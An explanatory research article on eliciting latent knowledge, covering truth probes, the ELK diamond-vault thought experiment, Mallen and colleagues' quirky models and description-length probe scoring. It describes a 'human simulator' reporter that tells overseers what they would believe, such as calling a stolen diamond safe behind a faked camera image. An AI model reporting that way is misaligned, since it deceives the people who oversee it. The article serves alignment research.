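# Measuring how cheaply truth and predicted human belief can be decoded from language model activations

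## Two ways to answer a question, and why their cost matters

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has inferred about the world, including facts that the people asking cannot check. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting text that people wrote, some of it true and some of it false. A model that predicts true and false text well may represent both its best estimate of the true answer to a question and a forecast of what a particular person would reply. Developers who train the model on human answers want the estimate of the truth, but they may get the forecast, and the training data often doesn't determine which they get.

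If one answer is easier to extract from the network's internal state, a learning process that tends toward easy solutions may end up with that one. Researchers can at least partly measure how easy each answer is to extract by using small classifiers called probes.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to a token's vector, using that vector and those of earlier tokens, and adds it to the vector. The vector at the last token of a sentence can therefore reflect the whole sentence. The running total of these updates is called the residual stream, and its values on a given input are activations. Activations depend on the input, unlike the model's weights, which are set in training and stay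 the same for every input.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at each position. When the model processes "The city of Paris is in France.", you can record the 4,096 numbers at the final full stop for each of the 32 layers.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from those numbers while the model itself stays frozen. The common kind is linear. For an activation vector $h$ it outputs

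$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ is a vector as long as $h$, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ squashes any score into the range from 0 to 1. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses exactly this form to test whether a model has marked a multiple-choice option as correct before it answers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the usual reason for staying linear: a more flexible classifier could score well by learning a complicated boundary that matches no single direction in the activations. With a linear probe, success means that the information lay along one direction already.

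Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is worse than the idea. Take one positive example and one negative example at random, and ask how often the probe gives the positive one the higher score:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[s(h^{+}) > s(h^{-})]$$

Ten true statements and ten false ones make 100 pairs of one true and one false statement. If the true statement scores higher in 90 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.0. The same measure works for other labels. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses it to measure how often a successful attempt at a problem scores higher than a failed attempt at the same problem.

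Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image classifiers, and Azaria and Mitchell later trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes failed even on negation, which suggested that they had found a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training set. Poulis and colleagues reproduce this failure. Their probe for plain statements about cities is nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia."), the same probe's AUROC drops to about 0 between layers 4 and 10, which means it ranks almost every false statement above almost every true one. It begins to work for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

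So a high score can come from finding a stand-in for truth. Sentence polarity is a crude stand-in, which we can detect with a few negated sentences. The labeler's beliefs are a much better stand-in.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and outputs the footage that would follow. A search procedure uses the predictor to check many action sequences, then carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to a human. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the lens, and in either case the diamond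 would still look safe on camera.

But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the swap somewhere in its computation. So the proposal is to attach a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers, but only for situations simple enough that they feel sure what happened. The hope is that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

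Two very different reporters would pass that training. Christiano and colleagues describe them by treating both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities, so that observing some variables lets you infer others. Suppose the human has one variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what sits at each point in space. The **direct translator** finds the diamond among these points and reports which of the human's categories its location falls under, so its answer reflects what the model has inferred. The **human simulator** uses only the predictor's variables for the footage and the actions. It runs the human's inference on those and reports what a human would believe on seeing the same evidence.

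| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a faked picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up on a contest for solutions, compares the safe diamond with the hidden theft and explains that the simulator must give the same answer for both because the footage is identical. The training set contains plenty of safe diamonds and visible robberies, on which the reporters agree, but no hidden thefts, because nobody could label them correctly.

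The same problem can arise without cameras. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to everyday use of language models, in which a model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts. Predicting whether the code works and predicting what the engineer would say give the same answers until the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the same two terms to language models, replacing the person watching the vault with a human judge who sees limited evidence.

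### What a labeler's mistakes do

Suppose the labeler sometimes gets a training question wrong in a predictable way. The simulator reproduces the mistake and the translator does not, so the simulator scores better on agreement with the labels, the only standard available in training. If a labeler answers 10,000 questions and a predictable misconception makes 100 of the answers wrong, a perfect translator disagrees with 1% of the labels and a perfect simulator with none. Unpredictable mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key, lower both scores equally because neither reporter can predict them.

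Friedl and colleagues formalize this by proving that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a simulator of the evaluator. An agent is robustly capable if its behavior is optimal for the training objective under every possible shift in its environment, which no real training run achieves. A network that has stopped short of the optimum could well lack a misconception because it was rare in training or because representing it would take too much capacity.

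Removing the evaluator's mistakes from training only makes the translator tie with the simulator. A second theorem by Friedl and colleagues covers an evaluator who is always right in training but errs somewhere outside it. Any training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then return the simulator, and no feedback that depends only on behavior can rule this out. The theorem establishes only that this outcome is possible, and it assumes indifference. Actual learning algorithms aren't indifferent because they have an inductive bias, a tendency to land on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Developers can strengthen this bias by adding a penalty to the training objective.

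Write $L_T$ and $L_S$ for the translator's and the simulator's average loss on the training labels, $R_T$ and $R_S$ for their penalties, and $\lambda$ for the weight on the penalty. Training that minimizes the sum of loss and penalty favors the translator when

$$\lambda\,(R_S - R_T) > L_T - L_S$$

With no labeling mistakes, the right-hand side is zero, and training favors the reporter with the lower cost, however small the difference. With mistakes, the translator's cost has to be lower by enough to offset them. Christiano and colleagues set labeling errors aside because any method that favored the translator on perfect data would also tolerate some errors, and there are plausible ways to keep errors few. One is to penalize an answer only when a human finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative. Another is to find the few examples that most influence the reporter's answers in confusing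 situations, and relabel or discard them. Whether the margin would be wide enough depends on the difference in cost, which nobody had measured.

### Is translation simpler?

At first sight, a penalty on complexity, such as a penalty on large weights, should favor the translator over the simulator. The simulator needs the human's entire model of the world, with every concept and the relations between them, plus a procedure for drawing inferences in it. The translator needs only a recipe for identifying each concept from the predictor's variables, such as how to tell where the diamond is. If the questions are only about diamonds, the translator needs just one recipe, while the simulator still needs most of the human's model and inference procedure.

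In the counterexample, the simulator's complexity depends on the human's model, which has a fixed size, while the translator's also depends on the predictor's model, which can grow. For example, a predictor might use low-level physics to model a room, and the question might be how many people are in it. If the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, the translator can be short. If it uses molecules, then atoms, then fields, the translator has to cross more and more levels of description to get back to "people", and it may eventually become more complex than the simulator.

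Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The imagined humans see only counts of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or drift diagonally. The translator must store the exact cell pattern of each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The simulator must store how the objects behave, which they argue grows more slowly, so the simulator is the shorter program when the objects are large enough.

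The physics example refutes the claim that translation is *always* simpler. The paper presenting it acknowledges that the example is unrealistic and could not scale forever, since the world has finite complexity. One coherent failure was enough because the goal was a method that works in the worst case. The example does not establish whether translation is simpler in any actual model.

A second threat to the translator, probably the more important one for language models, is that the predictor may already contain a model of the human that the simulator can reuse. The argument so far assumes that the simulator has to build this model from scratch. Christiano argued earlier in 2021, in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, that an AI that must predict people for its main task can reuse that machinery to predict their answers, but may have to build new machinery to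 put its own conclusions into human terms. The vault report sets this case aside because the simulator can win even without an existing model. But a language model spends most of its training predicting what people write, so it probably has a model of them to reuse.

### Is translation faster?

A related argument concerns computation time. To answer even one question, the simulator has to run inference through the human's whole model, while the translator only has to look up the answer. Penalizing slow reporters should therefore favor the translator.

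The same growth undermines the first version of this idea. If the predictor's model has $10^{13}$ variables, answering almost any question may require reading a great many of them, and the computation adds up even when each one takes little to read. Meanwhile, the amount of computation the simulator needs seems to stay the same.

The translator can save computation by reusing the inference the predictor has already done to predict the footage. The simulator has to do more inference to keep lowering its loss, because inference is hard and neither the human nor the simulator does it perfectly. As systems get bigger and do more inference, the translator can reuse more of it. The saving in complexity does not grow in this way, because reuse can save at most the length of the human's model, which is constant.

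The reply works only if the training questions require difficult inference. If a person could answer them all with a little thought, the simulator again needs only a small, fixed amount of computation, and translation is slower once the predictor is large enough. Encrypted text is extremely hard to infer, but it gives neither reporter an advantage because neither can decode it. For the translator to be faster, the questions must have answers that are hard to infer from the evidence but easy to look up in the predictor, and the simulator must have no faster shortcut. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone might build such a set of questions, and considered this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones. A speed penalty can also favor a table of memorized training answers, which is the fastest reporter under some measures of time but useless on new questions.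 Preventing that requires adding a complexity penalty, which is subject to the complexity counterexample.

A refinement of the speed penalty counts the reporter's computation plus all the computation that produced the predictor activations the reporter chooses to read. This looks promising for the translator, which can answer "no" once the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the camera will reveal the theft.

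But what the human will believe can sometimes be predicted before what will actually happen. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if no one can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear what the human will believe, but whether the diamond will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter that minimizes computation can stop at that point and answer "yes".

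### Computing, decoding and learning

These arguments all concern predictors that nobody has built. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether language models reason mostly in human concepts or partly in ways that have no short explanation. Experiments on existing models can test whether the correct answers to a set of questions are easier to read out of the activations than the answers a particular labeler would give. Researchers make this question tractable by building test cases such as "quirky" models, which they fine-tune to make systematic errors when a particular name appears in the prompt.

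"Cheaply" can mean three things here, and the theoretical arguments tend to run them together.

*Computing* is the work the model does before the answer is present in its activations at all. Poulis and colleagues show that some statements need much more of this work than others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth of simple statements about cities becomes readable in the early to middle layers. The truth of "37 + 15 = 52" becomes readable much later, because the model first has to do the sum. The truth of statements that require counting, such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany", also becomes readable late. When the list has only two cities, it becomes readable early, apparently because the model can check two separate facts instead of counting.

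*Decoding* is the work of getting the answer from the activations once they contain it. In that experiment, every probe has 4,096 weights, whether it reads geography at an early layer or arithmetic at a late one, so in that respect decoding hardly changes from task to task. Other information may need a more complex probe. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on two open 7-billion-parameter models to recover what an all-knowing observer of a story would believe and what its protagonist would believe. Linear probes could recover both, with some bias toward the observer's beliefs. On one of the models, Mistral-7B, the study also tried a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, and accuracy rose overall, so some of the information was in a form that a linear probe misses. The bias toward the observer is only weak evidence that truth might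 be easier to decode than predicted human belief, because a character in a story is not the person labeling the data, and accuracy at a fixed probe size doesn't show how large a probe each answer needs.

*Learning* is the number of labeled examples it takes to find the decoder. This number can differ between two linear probes of the same size. If true and false statements lie far apart in the activations, a handful of examples is enough to find the direction between them. If the difference is small and the activations also contain many larger differences, the right $w$ exists, but finding it may take thousands of examples.

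A complexity penalty mainly measures how hard an answer is to decode. The penalty that counts the predictor's activations covers both computing and decoding. Neither covers learning, though developers are unlikely to get a reporter that needs more examples than they have. Probes work on frozen activations, so they don't measure the computation the model has already done, whether to locate the diamond or to forecast what the guard will think. In the vault story, the simulator was complex mainly because it had to include a model of the human. If a language model has already written its forecast of the labeler's answer into the residual stream, the simulator can look that answer up, as the translator does with the truth. Which answer is easier to decode then depends on how the particular model represents the two. Only training a learner on a weaker labeler's answers can show whether it adopts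 the easier one.

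## Getting labels for truth and for the labeler's belief

To compare how easily truth and belief can be decoded, you need two sets of labels for the same questions. Truth labels are the correct answers, and belief labels are the answers a particular labeler or persona gives, including mistakes. The questions on which the labels differ form the disagreement set, which provides most of the useful information in the comparison.

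### What makes a fair pair

Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions, of which the labeler gets 900 right. One measure of cost is codelength, the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Suppose a label costs 0.2 bits on the 900 questions where truth and belief agree. On the other 100, a truth label still costs 0.2 bits but a belief label costs 0.6. The totals are

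$$\text{truth: } 900(0.2) + 100(0.2) = 200 \text{ bits} \qquad \text{belief: } 900(0.2) + 100(0.6) = 240 \text{ bits}$$

Belief labels are three times as hard to decode as truth labels on questions where the two differ, but only 20% harder overall. The difference is even less visible in overall accuracy, because a probe that decodes only truth still matches 90% of the belief labels. Experimenters should therefore report results separately for the questions where the labels differ, and they need many such questions. With 100 test questions, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

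With yes-or-no questions, you can't train on the disagreement set alone, because every belief label there is the opposite of the truth label. Flipping the signs of $w$ and $b$ in a linear probe for truth gives an equally good probe for belief, so truth and belief come out equally easy to decode, whatever the model represents. The training data must also include questions that the labeler gets right. Ideally, all four combinations of truth and belief are equally common, so that you can't predict one label from the other.

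Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, wrote statements for historical personas that cover all four combinations of true or false and believed or rejected by the persona. For Darwin, one false but believed statement is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* takes a similar precaution with a probe for sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a user's false claim. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that had only learned to detect agreement would misclassify them.

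Class balance also affects the comparison. If half the truth labels are "yes" but 90% of the belief labels are, someone who knows only those proportions can transmit truth labels at 1 bit each and belief labels at about 0.47 bits each. Belief would therefore look easier to decode even if no one had used the model's activations.

Both probes should also read the same inputs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models. The correct responses came from the default assistant, and the false ones from the same models playing 15 personas, such as a flat-earther. In the first version, the opening instruction that set up the persona gave away every label, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction rather than truth. They therefore made a second version that places the correct and the false response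 under the same persona instruction. Many of the eight published probes they tested did especially badly on it.

The truth and belief probes also need to use the same token position. Activations at the end of a question differ from those at the first word of the answer, so a truth probe at one position and a belief probe at the other would differ in more than their labels.

### How the quirky models work

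In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a labeler whose mistakes they could specify exactly. They assembled 12 datasets of two-choice questions and gave each dataset a rule for wrong answers. Then they fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow the rule when it contained "Bob".

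The two prompts differ only in the name. A question about capitals reads "Does Bob think that Los Angeles is the capital of California, United States?" In the arithmetic datasets, the name comes at the end, as in "37 + 15 = 62. Bob:". The model then continues with "True" or "False".

In the capitals dataset, Bob considers a city the capital if it is the most populous city in its administrative region. In the addition dataset, he accepts a result only if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so he thinks 37 + 15 is 62. In the inference dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies or contradicts another, the hypothesis. Bob's answer depends only on whether the hypothesis contains "not", "nobody", "no", "never", "nothing" or "none". This rule copies a known flaw in such datasets, where the wording of a hypothesis often reveals the answer.

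Mallen and colleagues wanted somewhat plausible mistakes, so they didn't just reverse the correct labels or add random errors. Neither method would have helped measure how easily a probe can decode the labels. Reversed labels are exactly as easy to decode as the originals, and random errors are hard for any probe to fit because they have no pattern.

The capitals rule can produce all four combinations:

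| City | Is it the capital? (Alice) | Is it the most populous? (Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, Massachusetts | Yes | Yes |
| Sacramento, California | Yes | No |
| Los Angeles, California | No | Yes |
| San Diego, California | No | No |

Other rules leave out some combinations of Alice's and Bob's labels. No sum is true for both of them, since 37 + 15 can't equal both 52 and 62. The problem is worse in the authors dataset, which asks whether a given person wrote a given book. Bob says yes if the first name is right. The real author always has the right first name, so Alice and Bob disagree only about wrong authors whom Bob accepts. Every truth label in the disagreement set is therefore "no", which leaves AUROC undefined, so Mallen and colleagues had to leave the dataset out of their results on disagreements.

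They started from eight base models: six from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plus Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning each on each dataset separately gave 96 quirky models. To change the models as little as possible, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix:

$$W' = W + BA$$

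At rank 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty. For addition it is the size of the smaller number, for capitals how small the city is, and for inference how badly a range of Pythia models predict the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues call the easiest 25% of examples easy and the hardest 25% hard. Researchers can then train a probe on the easy examples, which stand in for questions that people can check, and test it on the hard ones. The split sometimes upsets the class balance. In a dataset that asks whether a city has more than 30,000 people, the easy examples are all large cities, so the correct answer is always yes.

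### When Bob's rule is on the surface

A text search is enough to apply Bob's inference rule, and the same is true of the rules in two of the other datasets. For product reviews, the rule is whether the review contains any of 2,000 positive words, and for science questions it is whether the proposed answer appears in the accompanying passage. If belief labels turn out to be easy to decode on these three datasets, the likely reason is that word matching is easy, and the result would be weak evidence of how easily a model's representation of a person can be decoded.

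The other nine rules need knowledge or calculation. In the five arithmetic datasets, the model must work out something close to the true result before applying Bob's change. In the four datasets about cities and authors, Bob substitutes one fact for another. For instance, to decide whether a city lies in the Northern Hemisphere, he checks whether its longitude is positive, which is the test for the Eastern Hemisphere. Even then, if Bob's labels are easy to decode, that might only mean that longitude is easy to read from the activations.

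The surface rules are still relevant, because real labelers also rely on superficial cues, and a learner trained on their answers could pick up those cues just as easily. But the human simulator in the vault story reasons from evidence to a belief, and none of Bob's 12 rules requires such reasoning.

The first control is to train the same probe on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. The probe needs something like the average embedding over the whole prompt, because the final token in these prompts is usually just a colon or a question mark. If that average is enough to predict Bob's labels, the network's layers contributed little to the probe's success.

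This control can remove much of an apparent success. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT, an early language model, with embeddings that ignore context. When the task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, the estimated information about the labels was higher for BERT in only five of 11 languages. The paper also proves that activations can't contain more information about a label than the original sentence does, though a network can make that information easier to use.

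Subtracting one probe's score from the other's is the obvious comparison, but it can mislead when the embeddings and the activations hold different parts of the answer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead give the embeddings to both probes. With $B$ for the embeddings, $\phi$ for the activations and $0$ for a placeholder vector of zeros, the contribution of the activations is

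$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

where Perf is the probe's performance. The choice of method can change the picture. On ELMo, another early model, the simple subtraction put the first contextual layer 0.04 bits ahead of the second for coarse parts of speech. Under conditional probing the lead shrank to 0.02 bits, because some of what the second layer seemed to lack was already in the embeddings.

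Hewitt and colleagues point out that the method also works with description length. Suppose encoding each of Bob's inference labels takes 0.05 bits when the probe has only the embeddings, and 0.04 bits when it also has a middle layer. Suppose each truth label takes 0.95 bits with the embeddings alone and 0.30 bits with the middle layer added. Belief is much easier to decode, but the network's processing has reduced the description length by only 0.01 bits per label for belief, compared with 0.65 for truth.

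A second control runs the same prompts through the model as it was before fine-tuning. That model hasn't been trained on Bob's beliefs, so if the belief labels are already easy to decode, the reason must be the rule or the fact behind it. If they become easy to decode only afterward, fine-tuning made them so. This matters because, as Mallen and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural circuitry, and Bob's beliefs didn't have to share space with large amounts of other knowledge. A model that learns about real labelers from ordinary text gets no such dedicated training.

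The control needs a new probe for each model. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents truth, so an old probe may fail even if the information is still easy to decode. In one Llama model that Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned into broad misbehavior, the new truth direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the old one, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

Neither control distinguishes a probe that decodes Bob's belief from one that decodes the model's upcoming answer, because the two are the same when the prompt names Bob. Von Klinski and colleagues separate belief from answer with personas who privately hold a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", but may or may not express it. Experiments on quirky models would need a similar separation, for example by asking for Alice's answer and testing whether a probe can still recover Bob's.

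### Stories, weaker models and students

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. These stories also provide well-matched labels for truth and belief with little extra work. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used them with probes that recovered the beliefs of both a protagonist and an all-knowing observer. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. Each version appears once with the statement that the pitcher contains oat milk and once with the statement that it contains almond milk. The four texts cover every combination of whether the statement is true and whether Noor believes it, and both probes read the same final token.

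The stories also allow surface shortcuts, such as favoring the object mentioned last or repeating the only one mentioned. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) randomizes the order of the clauses and includes two colors in each false-belief story. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, one small model scored 0.94 when the text contained only one color but 0.28 when it contained two, below the 0.50 expected from choosing between them at random. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) balances its materials further, using 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios. The versions vary whether the character sees the object move, how the question refers to the belief, and which location comes first and last.

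A large probe might also memorize its training examples. To check for this, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, retrained their belief probes on shuffled labels. The retrained probes performed at chance, so the original probes' high scores were not due merely to having many weights.

Steele and colleagues distinguish between beliefs stated in a text ("Anna believes the cup is blue") and beliefs that a reader has to derive from what a character could see. Derived beliefs are closer to what the human simulator computes. But the truth is also given in the story, so these experiments don't involve knowledge that the model learned in training and the labeler lacks. The experiments are more like the case of a guard watching a camera than that of an annotator with a misconception about medicine.

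A weaker model can serve as the labeler instead. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tune a small model on correct answers and use its predictions on new questions to train a larger one. This is cheap, works for almost any task, and produces mistakes that depend on the question, but they may not be the mistakes humans make. Burns and colleagues warn that strong models may have no features suited to imitating a weak model, whereas future models will probably represent human behavior prominently. A test with a weak model's labels could therefore make the labeler's belief look harder to decode than it would be with a human labeler.

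Using real human mistakes avoids that problem. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) provides 1.7 million answers by 5,000 school students to 3,395 mathematics problems, including what the students wrote. In one problem, students had to work out how many batches of spice mix they could make from 9 cups of chili powder if each batch takes ¾ cup. The answer is 12, but one student wrote 27.

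This dataset could be adapted for comparing probes, though it wasn't designed for that. If the question is whether the answer is 27, the truth label is "no" and the student's belief label is "yes", and the labels swap if the question is whether the answer is 12. For problems that the student solved, both labels are "yes" or both are "no". Since 38.5% of the answers are wrong, the two labels would often differ.

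### The labeler's answer and the model's forecast of it

Students' answers show what the students believed, whereas a human simulator inside a model can only represent the model's prediction of those beliefs, which can be very wrong. Worden and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether students would answer questions correctly. Its predictions were correct for 85.4% of the right answers but only 12.6% of the wrong ones. The models they tested did somewhat better at identifying the most common wrong choice on a multiple-choice question, with 47.9% accuracy against 35.8% for random guessing, so typical mistakes may be easier to predict than an individual's.

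Models show a similar bias when predicting choices outside the classroom. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared several models' predictions with a large dataset of human decisions and found that the models expected people to choose more rationally than they did. If models generally overestimate how well people reason, predicted beliefs will be closer to the truth than actual beliefs, and the disagreement set will shrink.

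If a probe needs many bits to recover students' actual mistakes, the model's predictions of their answers may be hard to decode, or they may be easy to decode but wrong. Labels taken from the model's own predictions, which you can get by asking it what the student would write, help to tell these cases apart. However, the model may represent more about the student than its answers show, or its predictions may change when the question is worded differently.

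It is worth collecting both the answers people actually give and the answers the model predicts they will give. Training rewards agreement with the actual answers, so they determine whether a model gains by imitating the labeler. The predicted answers are what a simulator could read from the current model. The two can differ even for Bob, whose answers follow a rule. Mallen and colleagues found that some models had trouble learning his mistakes about capitals and authors, so his rule was a poor guide to what those models would predict for him.

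Truth labels have the same weakness. If the model hasn't learned the answer to a question, the correct label will be hard to decode from its activations, even if its best guess is easy to decode. To address this, von Klinski and colleagues sample five answers from the default assistant and drop questions on which it disagrees with the facts. A study comparing how easily truth and belief can be decoded could filter belief labels in a similar way, keeping a case where the labeler is wrong only if the model can both give the right answer and predict the labeler's wrong one.

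## Measuring description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) introduced codelength to score probes. They objected to accuracy because a large probe with plenty of data often does about as well on meaningless labels as on real ones. The meaningless labels take more effort to learn, and codelength measures both that effort and the remaining errors.

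Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace the underlying principle to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen and summarize the principle as the view that the best explanation of some data is its shortest description.

### From log loss to bits

Suppose a sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. They have agreed on a probe, which gives each possible label a probability. The sender wants to transmit the labels exactly, in as few bits as possible.

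The receiver has to know where one codeword stops and the next starts, so no codeword can be the beginning of another. If one label gets the codeword "0", no other codeword can start with 0, which uses up half of all possible messages. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter of them, and a codeword of $\ell$ bits uses up $2^{-\ell}$. These shares can't add up to more than 1, a rule known as Kraft's inequality:

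$$\sum_y 2^{-\ell(y)} \le 1$$

Shares that add up to 1 work like probabilities, so choosing codeword lengths means choosing a distribution $q$ with $\ell(y) = -\log_2 q(y)$. If the labels actually follow a distribution $p$, the average length is $-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y)$, which is smallest when $q = p$. The sender should therefore use $-\log_2 p(y \mid h)$ bits for a label $y$ that the probe gives probability $p(y \mid h)$. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, one with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.1 takes 3.3 bits. Fractions of a bit make sense because the sender can encode many labels together, which adds at most one bit to the whole sequence.

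For $n$ labels the codelength is

$$L_p(y_{1:n} \mid h_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

This is the log loss, or cross-entropy, that probes are trained to minimize. You can compute it without building the code or sending any data. Most software uses natural logarithms, so you divide the result by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ to get bits.

The simplest benchmark is the **uniform code**, which ignores the activations and gives all $K$ possible labels the same probability:

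$$L^{\text{unif}} = n \log_2 K$$

For 1,600 yes-or-no labels, that is 1,600 bits.

The formula for $L_p$ omits the bits needed to send the trained probe, because it assumes that the receiver already has it. Under that assumption, the sender could use a probe that had memorized every label, and the labels would take zero bits. A complete codelength has to include the probe. The direct solution is a two-part code, in which the sender first transmits the weights and then the labels. But a linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 parameters, which take 131,104 bits to send as 32-bit numbers, while the labels take only 1,600 bits without any probe. Most of the bits spent on the weights are wasted, since changing a weight in its sixth decimal place hardly affects any prediction. The online and variational codes avoid this waste in different ways.

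### The online code, step by step

The **online code**, also called the prequential code, never sends the weights. The receiver trains the probe from the labels that have already arrived.

1. The sender and receiver agree on an order for the questions, a type of probe, a training procedure (including its random seed), and a series of block ends $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$.
2. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels with the uniform code.
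3. Both of them train the same probe on those labels. The sender uses its predictions to encode the labels from $t_1 + 1$ to $t_2$, and the receiver uses the same predictions to decode them.
4. Both retrain on all $t_2$ labels, and the sender encodes the next block. They repeat this until the last label has arrived.

With $\theta_s$ for the weights learned from the first $t_s$ labels, the total is

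$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_s}(y_i \mid h_i)$$

In practice, one researcher plays both parts by training a probe on each block and recording its loss on the next. The probe always predicts labels it has not yet seen, so memorizing old labels doesn't help. A probe that learns quickly saves bits on all the later blocks.

Here is an invented example with 1,600 balanced yes-or-no labels and block ends at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600.

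| Labels sent | Labels available for training | Truth, bits per label | Truth, bits | Belief, bits per label | Belief, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.40 | 80 | 0.70 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.45 | 180 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.20 | 160 | 0.20 | 160 |
| Total | | | 500 | | 670 |

By the last block, the two probes are equally good. A researcher who trained on 800 labels and tested on the other 800 would conclude that truth and belief are equally easy to decode. But the codelengths differ by 170 bits because the truth probe needed fewer labels to become good.

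Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) found a similar effect with real data in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*. They superimposed three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and always used the red digit as the label. They then compared networks that saw only the red channel with networks that also saw one or both of the other channels. After 100,000 training examples, performance on held-out images did not clearly favor any network. But the online code was about 300 nats (430 bits) shorter for the red-only network, because the irrelevant channels had lengthened the other networks' codes during roughly the first 2,000 examples.

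The total description length is a sum over individual labels, so you can add up the bits for the disagreement set separately without training more probes.

### Data cost and model cost

A long code can mean that the probe never became good or that it took a long time to get there. Voita and Titov separate the two by looking at the loss of the final probe, with weights $\theta^*$ learned from all $n$ labels:

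$$\text{data cost} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{\theta^*}(y_i \mid h_i), \qquad \text{model cost} = L^{\text{online}} - \text{data cost}$$

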